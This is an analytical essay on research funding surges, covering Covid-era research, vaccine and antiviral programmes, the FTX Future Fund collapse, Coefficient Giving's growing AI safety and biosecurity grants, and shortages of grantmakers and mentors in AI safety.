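The virus would have disrupted research even without any new money. Laboratories closed, hospitals kept visitors out, and parents looked after children at home. *Potentially Long-Lasting Effects of the Pandemic on Scientists* (2021), a survey by Jian Gao, Yian Yin and colleagues, found that scientists who did no Covid research reported starting 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. Grants had not drawn these scientists into Covid research, so most of their lost projects must have had other causes. The surge in Covid funding probably did the most damage in hospitals, where every trial relied on the same nurses. Nobody seems to have separated the effects of the money from those of the virus well enough to say how much cancer or heart research the money displaced.

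### What the vaccines owed to earlier research

The benefits of the vaccines far outweighed the waste on trials. Oliver Watson and colleagues used a model to estimate in 2022 that Covid vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the vaccines would still be among the best uses of public money on record.

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna injected its first volunteer about nine weeks later, and the FDA authorised two vaccines in December. Most of the science behind the vaccines was older. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had found how to alter messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, so that the immune system reacted less strongly to it. Other researchers had developed fatty particles to carry RNA into cells. By 2017 a group including Barney Graham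 of NIAID and Jason McLellan, then at Dartmouth, had worked out how to stabilise the spike protein of the MERS coronavirus, which had killed fewer than a thousand people. Their method held the protein in the shape that the immune system most needs to recognise.

*US Public Investment in Development of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* (Lalani et al., 2023) puts the American government's spending at $31.9 billion, of which only $337 million, about 1%, came before the pandemic. BARDA, which was created during the biodefence surge, provided $148 million of that early money. About $29.2 billion of the total went on buying doses. These sums leave out private investment and much basic research with no direct link to the vaccines, so they understate the cost of the groundwork. Still, the government could spend tens of billions of dollars well in 2020 largely because it had spent a few hundred million earlier,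 when few people were worried about a pandemic.

The vaccine trials were also much better coordinated than the drug trials. The government backed six leading candidates instead of repeating its mistake with VaxGen, when it relied on one company. NIAID combined existing trial networks, including those for HIV vaccines, to help test the candidates. The HIV networks had not produced a successful vaccine after decades of work, and by that measure they would have looked like a poor investment in 2019, but they had the clinics and staff that the Covid trials needed.

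Wechsler reported that Moncef Slaoui, who helped run the vaccine programme, regretted that the same central approach had not worked for drugs. One reason is that any hospital could test a pill already in its pharmacy, while only a few companies could make a new vaccine. With so few candidates, the vaccine trials were easier to coordinate.

### The antiviral centres

Testing old drugs was quick, but new antivirals had to build on earlier chemistry. Pfizer's Paxlovid, which the FDA authorised in December 2021, grew out of a compound the company had designed against SARS in 2003 and shelved when that outbreak ended. In May 2022 NIAID awarded about $577 million to set up nine Antiviral Drug Discovery centres, because the government wanted more such compounds ready before the next pandemic (NIH, 2022).

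Each centre brought together academic laboratories, and several had drug companies as partners. The centres were to find weak points in viruses, design molecules to attack those points, and take the best molecules through the laboratory and animal studies that come before human trials. Besides coronaviruses, they covered six other virus families, including those of Ebola, dengue and the common cold. One centre was in Galveston, Texas, which had also led a regional biodefence centre after 2001, so the new programme could draw on secure laboratories and people from the earlier surge in funding.

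After three years, the centres had promising compounds but no approved drug, which is unsurprising because a new drug commonly takes a decade or more. Chemists at the University of California, San Francisco, one of the nine centres, designed molecules that block an enzyme coronaviruses need to multiply. Tyler Detomasi and colleagues reported in 2025 that three doses of one of these molecules, AVI-4773, cut the amount of virus in infected mice more than a millionfold. It was a good candidate for further testing but still far from a treatment, since many drugs that work in mice fail in people. Another centre, led by the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative and its partners, published its data openly, so other chemists can build on its results.

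In March 2025 the NIH terminated the programme along with other Covid research. According to Scientific American's *COVID Research Funding to Be Slashed, NIH Documents Show*, the agency gave the same reason HHS gave for cancelling the health departments' grants, that the pandemic was over. That reason hardly applied to research on Ebola or dengue. McLellan, by then at the University of Texas at Austin, lost a project on drugs against several types of virus, and he said only a small part of the grant had involved the Covid virus. The reasonable argument that a long-term programme should compete for money in the ordinary budget, instead of relying on emergency funds, would justify only a planned transfer or a final year to finish experiments.

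By ending the awards, the government saved only what remained of the $577 million, because the centres had already been spending the money for almost three years. It also gave up much of the chance to learn which compounds were worth developing further. Private companies are unlikely to take over the work, because these drugs, like anthrax vaccine, have few private customers. The published results remain available, but university teams that depend on a single large grant often break up when it ends. Pfizer could return to its SARS compound in 2020 partly because it still had chemists and a development team to work on it.

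## Private funders of biosecurity and AI safety since 2020

Governments supplied most of the money in the surges described so far, but two smaller fields have depended on private donors. One is the part of biosecurity that deals with catastrophic pandemics, including any that someone might engineer. The other is AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing disasters.

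Both fields have relied mainly on the fortune of one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, works through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion that the organisation has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That total also covers other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare.

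### Why there were so few donors

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT launched. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith that the idea seemed weird to people at the time. The organisation thought a disaster was unlikely but would matter enough to deserve attention anyway. Many of its early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

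Berger argues that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical case but no majority of voters and no paying customers behind them. This explains the early years well. Preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, so nobody in particular has much reason to pay for it. By the time of the name change, the organisation had spent more than $580 million on AI safety, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. That included $30 million in 2017 for OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory.

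Other donors have since arrived, but funding is still concentrated among a few donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives these rough estimates for the five largest.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
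| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient accounts for nearly three-quarters of the bulletin's 2025 total, which includes the smaller funders, and a little over half of the 2026 total. Coefficient is clearly the field's dominant funder, even though the bulletin counts some money twice and uses an outside estimate of Coefficient's 2025 funding that is higher than Coefficient's own figure.

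Coefficient's mistakes therefore affect the rest of the field. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years recommending AI policy grants there, thinks it has probably hired too slowly. In a discussion of Hazell (2026), *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, he added that ideally one organisation's slow hiring wouldn't affect everyone else so much.

### Biosecurity money after Covid

In the early 2020s, foundations spent very roughly $1 billion a year on protection against disease outbreaks. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation were the largest donors. Most of the money went to disease surveillance, vaccines, drug-resistant infections and basic research on how microbes cause illness. Perhaps 4% funded work aimed at the worst pandemics, and Open Philanthropy provided most of that.

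Coefficient Giving began working on biosecurity five years before Covid, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Its grants have paid for better masks for essential workers, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens. Other grants support rules for screening DNA orders, to prevent laboratories from unknowingly selling the parts of a dangerous virus.

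Covid did little at first to increase this spending. Open Philanthropy had granted about $191 million for biosecurity by February 2024, or $20 million to $25 million a year since 2015. It gave $30 million in 2024, only about a third more than that average. Governments had by then spent tens of billions of dollars on vaccines alone.

One likely reason is that Open Philanthropy already took pandemics seriously, so Covid gave it less new reason to act than it gave other funders. The pandemic could also have brought in new donors, and in 2022 it seemed to have brought in a very large one.

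### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire by founding FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. *Announcing the Future Fund* promised at least $100 million that year and said the fund could in principle deploy up to $1 billion.

A small staff could not assess that many grants in the usual way, so the FTX Future Fund experimented. It let anyone apply during a three-week open call. It also gave budgets to "regrantors", part-time grantmakers from outside the fund who could recommend projects from their own networks. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21 regrantors, and by April there were more than 100. The staff usually reviewed a regrantor's choice within 72 hours, mainly checking for conflicts of interest and possible harm.

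By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Who chose the grant | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors and other outside recommenders | 168 | $31 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27 million |
| Staff, from their own contacts and research | 25 | $73 million |

The fund passed its minimum target for the year in about four months. About $30 million went to preventing and recovering from biological and other catastrophes, as much as Open Philanthropy spent on biosecurity in all of 2024. Another $20 million went to AI.

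Regranting involved many people in choosing grants but accounted for less than a quarter of the money. More than half of the total went to 25 projects that the staff already knew about and thought were good. The staff had expected other donors to fund the best of these anyway, so some of the money probably replaced other donations. The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted about 4% of them. The staff thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than they hoped, and that an hour spent on their other activities produced more than twice as much value as an hour spent on the call. They planned a systematic review of regranting for October.

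The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022) reported their resignation letter in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. The five signatories, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, said they were "devastated" that it looked as though the fund could not honour many of the grants it had promised, and apologised to grantees for the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" many of them were in. Courts later established that Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money.

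Some grantees lost money they had been promised, and others were afraid to spend money they had received, because the people winding up a bankrupt company can try to recover earlier payments for its creditors, even from charities that did nothing wrong. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarising a Reuters report, described some university researchers who never received their grants and others who were trying to repay theirs before a court could order it. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won more than $100,000 each.

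Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist projects in Britain and the United States, agreed to return $26.8 million, the largest repayment in this part of the charitable world. A spokesperson quoted in Batycka's *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried's fraud revelation* said this equalled everything the charity's British arm had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures then announced in *EV updates* that it would spin off its projects.

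Small grantees mostly avoided lawsuits to recover their grants, though they could not be sure of this in 2022. According to a court filing discussed under *Habryka's quick takes*, suing many of the smaller recipients of Effective Ventures' grants would have cost more than it was worth. One person who commented on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* had kept a small grant until the deadline for claims passed, then given all of it to charity instead of spending it on the original project or returning it to FTX's customers.

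The collapse was hardest on people who had changed careers. The fund wanted people to start new projects, and nearly half of its grants were for less than $50,000, which might support one person for several months. Someone who had left a job because of a promised grant could lose the new income without getting the old job back. Nobody seems to have counted how many people were in this position.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative funder, but FTX's collapse slowed its giving too. It suspended most new grants aimed at the long-term future while it reconsidered its plans, and said in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that many applicants would have to wait about a month. It kept its existing promises and agreed to consider FTX grantees who worked in its own areas, alongside its other applicants. The pause was reasonable, since Open Philanthropy suddenly had to cover a larger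 share of the field. But biosecurity and AI safety had so few donors that when one failed, no other could quickly make up the difference.

The Future Fund's speed did not cause this damage, because a slower fund with the same donor would have made fewer promises but left its grantees just as exposed. Paying every grant in full at the start would have helped grantees who were still waiting for their money, but not those who feared having to return it.

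### How quickly the money grew after 2024

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in the second half of 2026, gives the organisation's totals for both fields. The AI figures cover technical safety research, security and efforts to build up the field.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
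| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Many of the grants last two or three years, so grantees will not spend $1 billion on AI safety work in 2026. No absorption rate is available for these grants.

AI safety funding began to rise substantially about two years after ChatGPT alarmed the public in late 2022, and biosecurity funding rose about five years after Covid. Both budgets slightly more than doubled in 2025 and then more than doubled again. Coefficient more likely raised biosecurity funding because it became more worried about AI, including its possible use in making biological weapons, and because its donors became willing to spend faster on everything. If Covid had driven biosecurity funding, it would be odd for the increase to match AI's so closely.

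Several things delayed the increase in AI safety funding. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that technical safety research had lacked useful lines of enquiry, but that by early 2025 AI systems were good enough for more informative experiments, and the main shortages were money and talent. If so, much of the extra money would have achieved less in 2023, and it was sensible to wait.

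Berger also admits to wrongly expecting each year that AI progress would probably slow down. Coefficient had fewer staff to assess grants, too. By Hazell's count, the number working on grants for catastrophic risks roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025. Shares in Facebook's parent company, a large part of Moskovitz's wealth, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, which probably discouraged larger budgets. These causes overlapped, and the totals don't show how much each contributed to the delay.

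Even Coefficient Giving did not foresee how much it would commit. In March 2026, Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money later. In the spring, it expected to grant about $1 billion to AI safety and biosecurity combined. A few months later, it expected to grant more than $1 billion to AI safety alone. Forecasts of absorptive capacity are evidently of little use when the funder can change how it works within the year.

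### Are there too few grantmakers?

Coefficient says a shortage of grantmakers keeps it from giving even more. In its advertisement for at least ten new staff in 2026, it wrote, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding."

Hazell distinguishes two kinds of grantmaking at Coefficient. In passive grantmaking, staff assess and improve the proposals that arrive. In active grantmaking, they spot a gap, design a project to fill it and persuade somebody to run it. An active grant can take far more staff time per dollar than a passive one.

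In March 2026 Hazell spent 20 minutes estimating, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time. If they direct $1 billion in 2026, each will be responsible for an average of about $17 million to $33 million. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject plausible proposals, or leave them waiting too long, because nobody had time to assess them properly. Coefficient also paused a call for AI policy proposals, partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

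Hazell's first-hand account is evidence that the shortage was real, but Hazell was urging readers to become grantmakers. A backlog of plausible proposals also does not show how good the next $10 million of grants would have been.

The best-known evidence on that point comes from Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical AI safety team. The team's grants, which are much smaller than the totals above, rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. (The figures in Berger's letter, written after the year had ended, are $46 million and $157 million.) In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), Mendel wrote that the team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants within a year, and that the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. That would mean the best grants had tripled along with the weakest, and that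 the team was not yet near the limit of what the field could absorb.

One reason to believe Mendel is that a new grantmaker can open up a subject the team had neglected. A colleague commented on the post that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and worse grants for theoretical research and interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. In Adler's terms, each recruit starts near the top of a new curve of diminishing returns rather than further down the old one.

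Mendel also described how a researcher, Jason Gross, asked for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to try something more ambitious. They later founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove mathematically that software works as intended. They said they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

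However, the claim about impact per dollar is the team's judgement of its own grants, made in a post advertising jobs on the team. Mendel did not say how the team had measured impact, and most of the research was too recent to have had much. Tripling the staff also brought the team to only three grant investigators. A better test would have been to ask outside researchers to rate a sample of old and new grants without knowing which were which. Mendel's claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the next tripling would go as well.

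### Scott Alexander's objection

The strongest version of the case is *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) by Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI policy team. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million, and possibly more than $100 million, in the first year. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

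The writer Scott Alexander wondered why the money should stay in the bank instead of going to groups that could use it. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million and do more good than harm with it, even by Coefficient's own standards. They included METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and MATS, which trains researchers.

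Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker. It hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if the work is too difficult for temporary staff and the practice does harm.

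Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient. It might be able to do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. It might have found a use for more money only after its last grant. Or it might be waiting for Coefficient to assess its expansion. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all the groups on the list, most of them within the past year.

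The second reason is central to the disagreement. Alexander asked whether more money would do some good, while Muehlhauser asked whether it would do enough. Both could be right, because they assumed different minimum returns. But the minimum should depend on what the money would otherwise do. Coefficient itself has argued that money an organisation receives today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because hiring and planning take time. If $10 million would otherwise sit idle for a year, that is a reason to accept a somewhat weaker grant now.

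If an organisation wants to rely less on Coefficient, that limits how much of Coefficient's money it will accept, even if Coefficient hires more grantmakers. For example, if an organisation caps each funder's share of its budget at 60% and Coefficient already supplies that share, it must raise $4 million elsewhere before accepting another $6 million from Coefficient. This is a sensible precaution after the collapse of FTX, and it makes other donors' money the binding constraint for that organisation.

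The remaining reasons support Muehlhauser's claim that staff time was short. But Coefficient chose to spend much of that time on active grantmaking, and topping up a group it already knew would have taken less time. The choice was right if active grants are much better than passive ones. Berger says many of Coefficient's best grants were active ones, made after staff recruited a founder or helped build the organisation. But MATS, which Berger counts among Coefficient's most important grantees, began as a side project that students came up with themselves. Coefficient first backed it with $250,000 in 2019. Coefficient has not published a comparison of active and passive grants that includes the projects that failed.

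### How many grantmakers does a field need?

Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post tried to check the claim with arithmetic. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and there are about 50 grantmakers, there are 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten people, that is fewer than three organisations each. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. The commenter argued that a grantmaker could surely handle more than that.

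A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. This is partly right, because a grantmaker's workload comes mostly from new proposals and projects, so a fast-growing field needs more grantmakers than a stable one of the same size. The commenter answered that the number of people who could work on AI safety is almost unlimited, so by that standard no number of grantmakers would be enough. At some point a good grantmaker would do more good by running a project instead.

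The ratio shows that existing grantees alone can't account for the shortage. The case for more grantmakers depends on the value of finding new projects, which in turn depends on whether there are capable people to run them. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders were scarce too, but thought grantmakers could find more of them by spending more time looking.

Coefficient extended the deadline for its 2026 hiring round because it had too few applications, but it had received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Coefficient said it often hires fewer people than planned in a round because too few candidates meet its standard, and that managers have little time to supervise weaker ones. Muehlhauser said his team had hired people straight out of university who did well, but could take on only a limited number before it needed more experienced managers.

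The main shortage therefore seems to be of people who can manage grantmakers. American health departments had a similar problem in 2020, when they found it easier to recruit contact tracers than supervisors. A fellowship that let promising applicants make small grants under light supervision might help, and several commenters suggested something similar. Coefficient could also lower its hiring standard. Mendel said it was prepared to do so slightly, but worried about the long-term effects of going further.

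### Larger grants and fewer sign-offs

In 2026 Coefficient simplified its grantmaking so that its existing staff could do more. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient also shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delays, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

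Grants also became much larger. Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026. Grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is more than double what Coefficient had given Epoch AI in the previous four years.

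The largest AI safety grant went to a new organisation, Resolution, which set out in June 2026 to make research on controlling very capable AI more rigorous. In July it announced $160 million from Coefficient, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The process took six weeks from the first conversation. In 2025, Coefficient's whole technical safety team granted $157 million across more than 200 grants, which averaged less than $800,000.

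Coefficient can commit more in six weeks than one of its teams did in a year, so its number of grantmakers is not its only limit. How much it can give also depends on the size of its grants and how much checking it does. To that extent, Alexander was right that it could move more money with its existing staff. But larger grants leave less room for small and unfamiliar projects, which someone still has to find and assess. Coefficient says staff time remains its main constraint.

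Large grants also shift some of the difficulty to the recipient, which has to hire good people quickly. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million that the organisation can count on and $52 million that depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing. If recruitment goes badly, Coefficient can keep some of the $52 million without cancelling the project. The government's contract with VaxGen offered similar protection by paying only for delivered vaccine, but Resolution also gets early money, which VaxGen did not.

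Computing makes it easier for AI safety groups to use large sums. A laboratory that needs twice as much computing can buy it within weeks, whereas training a researcher takes years. Resolution plans to use AI systems for part of its research, so its output may depend less on headcount than a biology laboratory's does. It is harder to tell from a budget whether extra computing produces useful safety research.

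Some of the new money will go to higher pay. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it won't match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff. Coefficient encourages its grantees to raise salaries. Berger has said some of the people Coefficient wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at those companies. Higher pay may therefore bring researchers into the nonprofit field, but it adds much less to the field's capacity when one nonprofit hires from another.

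Resolution drew its founders from existing safety groups. According to Resolution, founder Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. The alignment team had been running a £30 million programme that funded outside research, so the move displaced some work and took experienced people from another funder. It could still be worthwhile if the founders achieve more together, and Resolution plans to give some of its money to outside researchers.

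For now, Resolution's staff depend on one donor, Coefficient, as the Future Fund's grantees depended on theirs. Resolution intends to raise money from several sources once it has results. Its staff face a smaller risk than those grantees did, because Good Ventures has been giving for 15 years and Coefficient raised more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. But if Coefficient changed its priorities, a large new organisation could still be left without an obvious replacement funder.

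## Mentors, trainees and jobs in AI safety

A grant for AI safety research produces nothing until it is spent on salaries or computing. By 2026 Coefficient's AI safety grants were more than doubling each year. The number of people doing the work was growing much more slowly, although thousands more were trying to join.

### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent jobs, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The total is based on guesses at the number of safety staff at each organisation on a list, drawn from websites, LinkedIn and published research.

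A similar estimate for 2022 was 400. The increase since then works out at 40% a year, but part of it isn't real because the earlier list missed some organisations. Trend lines through the new data give growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. These rates are probably too low, because the analysis assumes that every organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began.

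The total may also be too low. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had all risen since the 2022 version and suggested that the true number of technical researchers was 50% to 100% higher, which would put the whole field at roughly 1,400 to 1,700. The reply was that the assumption of constant staffing explained part of the rise, so the correction should probably be smaller.

Counts of safety staff depend even more on the definition used. The analysis lists 25 people at OpenAI. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson counted about 200 there and 373 across four AI companies, according to a summary by Mentat. That was 3.4% of the companies' employees. OpenAI grew between the two counts, but Olson probably also included many people who make existing products safer, whereas the analysis was meant to cover full-time research teams.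 The narrower count is the better guide to how many people could supervise a new researcher.

### From course to fellowship to job

Many newcomers begin with an introductory course, often one of BlueDot Impact's online ones. According to the wiki LongtermWiki, 37% of BlueDot's 2022 students went on to work full-time in AI safety. Some had surely planned to do so before they enrolled, and the students were looking for jobs before the rush of applicants that followed ChatGPT, so the figure is weak evidence of a student's chances now.

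The usual next step is a fellowship, a few months of research under an experienced supervisor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Most of those graduates cannot have found new jobs in the field. If the field had 1,700 jobs and grew by 30% a year, it would add about 510 jobs in a year. Departures also create some vacancies, and people who attend two fellowships are counted twice, but these adjustments would have to be very large to close the gap.

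MATS, which pairs fellows with mentors for about 12 weeks, publishes the most detailed records. Its completed applications almost doubled in about two years, from 1,184 to 2,210, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). About half the applicants for the summer 2026 cohort (1,059, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 2026) got far enough to apply to individual mentors. About 120 received offers and 108 accepted. About one in 18 applicants therefore received an offer, compared with one in three in summer 2022.

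Finishing the fellowship often doesn't lead straight to a job either. About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to 12 months, according to MATS.

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, down from the roughly 80% it reported earlier. The fall may only mean that recent graduates are still looking for jobs. A 2025 alumni survey gave higher figures, but only 123 people answered, and MATS (2026) warns that they were mostly the engaged and successful ones. Part-time and remote programmes probably place fewer of their graduates.

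Even an accurate employment rate would not show how many careers MATS changed, because the one in 18 applicants it accepts would tend to find work anyway. MATS could learn more by following the roughly 63 people on its 2026 waiting list. If most of them are working in the field by 2028, the fellowship probably made less difference than its employment rate suggests.

### Why employers turn away able people

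In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. Most worked on technical safety, so the findings on policy jobs rest on few interviews. Teichman chose organisations that MATS already knew, did all the analysis alone and reported general impressions instead of counts.

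The main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Employers said they had money for more junior staff but nobody to train them, so they looked for people who could choose their own research questions and work almost unsupervised from the start.

Suppose a research group has four senior members, each able to supervise three juniors. Once it has 12 juniors, it can't supervise any more. Five hundred people then apply for a thirteenth post, and 50 of them would do good work after a year of training. The group can't provide that training, so it looks for the rare applicant who doesn't need it, and may leave the post empty. Its managers will truthfully complain that they can't find people, even though 50 able applicants can't get hired.

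A bad hire also does more harm when supervisors are scarce, so employers rely heavily on people they trust. The employers in Teichman's interviews gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or a recommendation from a respected colleague in the field. Professors' references counted for little because professors describe all their students as brilliant. This makes fellowships valuable to employers as long trials, though some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who only does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people.

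Policy employers complained instead that many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, for example what powers an agency has or how Congress differs from the executive. People mostly learn this on the job. Citizenship rules or the need to live in Washington or Brussels shrink the pool of candidates further.

Employers are a reliable source on which posts they can't fill, but a less reliable one on why. A manager is more likely to blame a shortage of senior people than low pay or a clumsy hiring process. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since it asks donors to pay for training.

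### Is the shortage really of mentors?

At least for short fellowships, however, more people are willing to supervise than the largest programmes can use. By MATS's own figures, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows for winter 2024–25, when MATS expected to accept 80. The following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 of them supervised 98 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS's *Summer 2026* listed 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

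Both claims can be true. A MATS mentor gets a carefully chosen assistant for 12 weeks without paying a salary, along with help from MATS staff. Employing the same person for years is a much bigger commitment. MATS also turns away mentors whose research it thinks less promising, so it would not want to use all of the surplus. Still, the surplus suggests that more places, and more staff to run them, would increase supervision fairly quickly.

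In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, blamed a shortage of founders and training programmes for the slow growth in the number of working researchers. That number was growing only 1.25-fold a year, while applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold and applications from fellows 1.8-fold. Kidd thought the field gave researchers more status, and often more pay, than the people who build organisations for them to work in. Grantmakers had also sometimes held young organisations back for fear that they would grow too fast.

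Several replies to Kidd argued that founding a safety organisation is a poor job for a newcomer. Founders have to decide which problems matter, with no mentor and little feedback. Unlike a business that loses customers when its product is bad, a nonprofit with a bad research plan can continue for as long as its funder likes the plan. One experienced commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one founder who already knew the field well. If that is right, founders come from the same small pool as mentors, and every new organisation takes supervisors away from an existing one.

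Research managers are easier to find outside the field, because a good one need not be a great researcher. Anthropic's interpretability team was already looking for managers in 2024 and said its growth was "likely to be bottlenecked on management capacity", in a passage quoted under *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Senior operations staff also seem scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a market of committed juniors and experienced people with no particular interest in AI risk, while employers want people who are both experienced and committed. It also says there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. A commenter found this astonishing, because environmental groups, trade unions and churches have employed such people for decades.

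That exchange suggests that hiring is too selective, and there is some statistical evidence for this. MATS (2026) compared information about applicants with the ratings that mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in another and 26% in a third. A coding test predicted well who got in, but among those who did, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings.

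The coding result is weaker than it seems, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted. If nearly all of them could program well, differences in their scores would matter little, even if the test had rightly kept out many who couldn't. Still, when applications predict performance this poorly, a programme that takes one in 18 must be rejecting many people as good as those it accepts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. They could fill the empty places by drawing lots among applicants who just missed the standard, then compare how these fellows do with how those who met it do. This would cost little, and within two years they would know whether the standard was too high.

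Some employers have too few posts, however good the applicants are. Teichman heard of large organisations that had supervisors to spare but couldn't hire because of internal headcount rules. At smaller groups, a lack of managers and mentors seems to explain the shortage better, since funders were offering them more money than before. A headcount limit is by far the easiest of these problems to fix, because an executive can change it.

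### How fast mentors can multiply

Suppose each mentor trains three people over five years, and 30% of them become mentors. That adds 0.9 new mentors per existing mentor, so if no mentors leave, their number grows by a factor of 1.9 in five years, or about 14% a year. In general, if each mentor trains n people in t years and a share p of them become mentors, the number of mentors is multiplied each year by (1 + n × p)^(1/t).

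The table starts with 100 mentors and changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Growth a year | Mentors after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Three trainees in five years, 30% become mentors | 14% | 190 |
| Same, but 10% of mentors leave each year | 2% | 112 |
| Same, but only 10% of trainees become mentors | 5% | 130 |
| Six trainees in five years, 30% become mentors | 23% | 280 |
| Three trainees in five years, 60% become mentors | 23% | 280 |
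| Three trainees in three years, 30% become mentors | 24% | 291 |
| Six trainees in three years, 60% become mentors | 66% | 1,272 |

Money that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years. In the first row, there is then almost 17 times as much money per mentor as at the start. If 30% of trainees become mentors, each original mentor would have to train about 103 people in five years, or more than 20 a year, for the number of mentors to keep pace with the money. Even in the last row, with twice as many trainees, twice the success rate and much shorter training, the number of mentors grows far more slowly than doubling every year.

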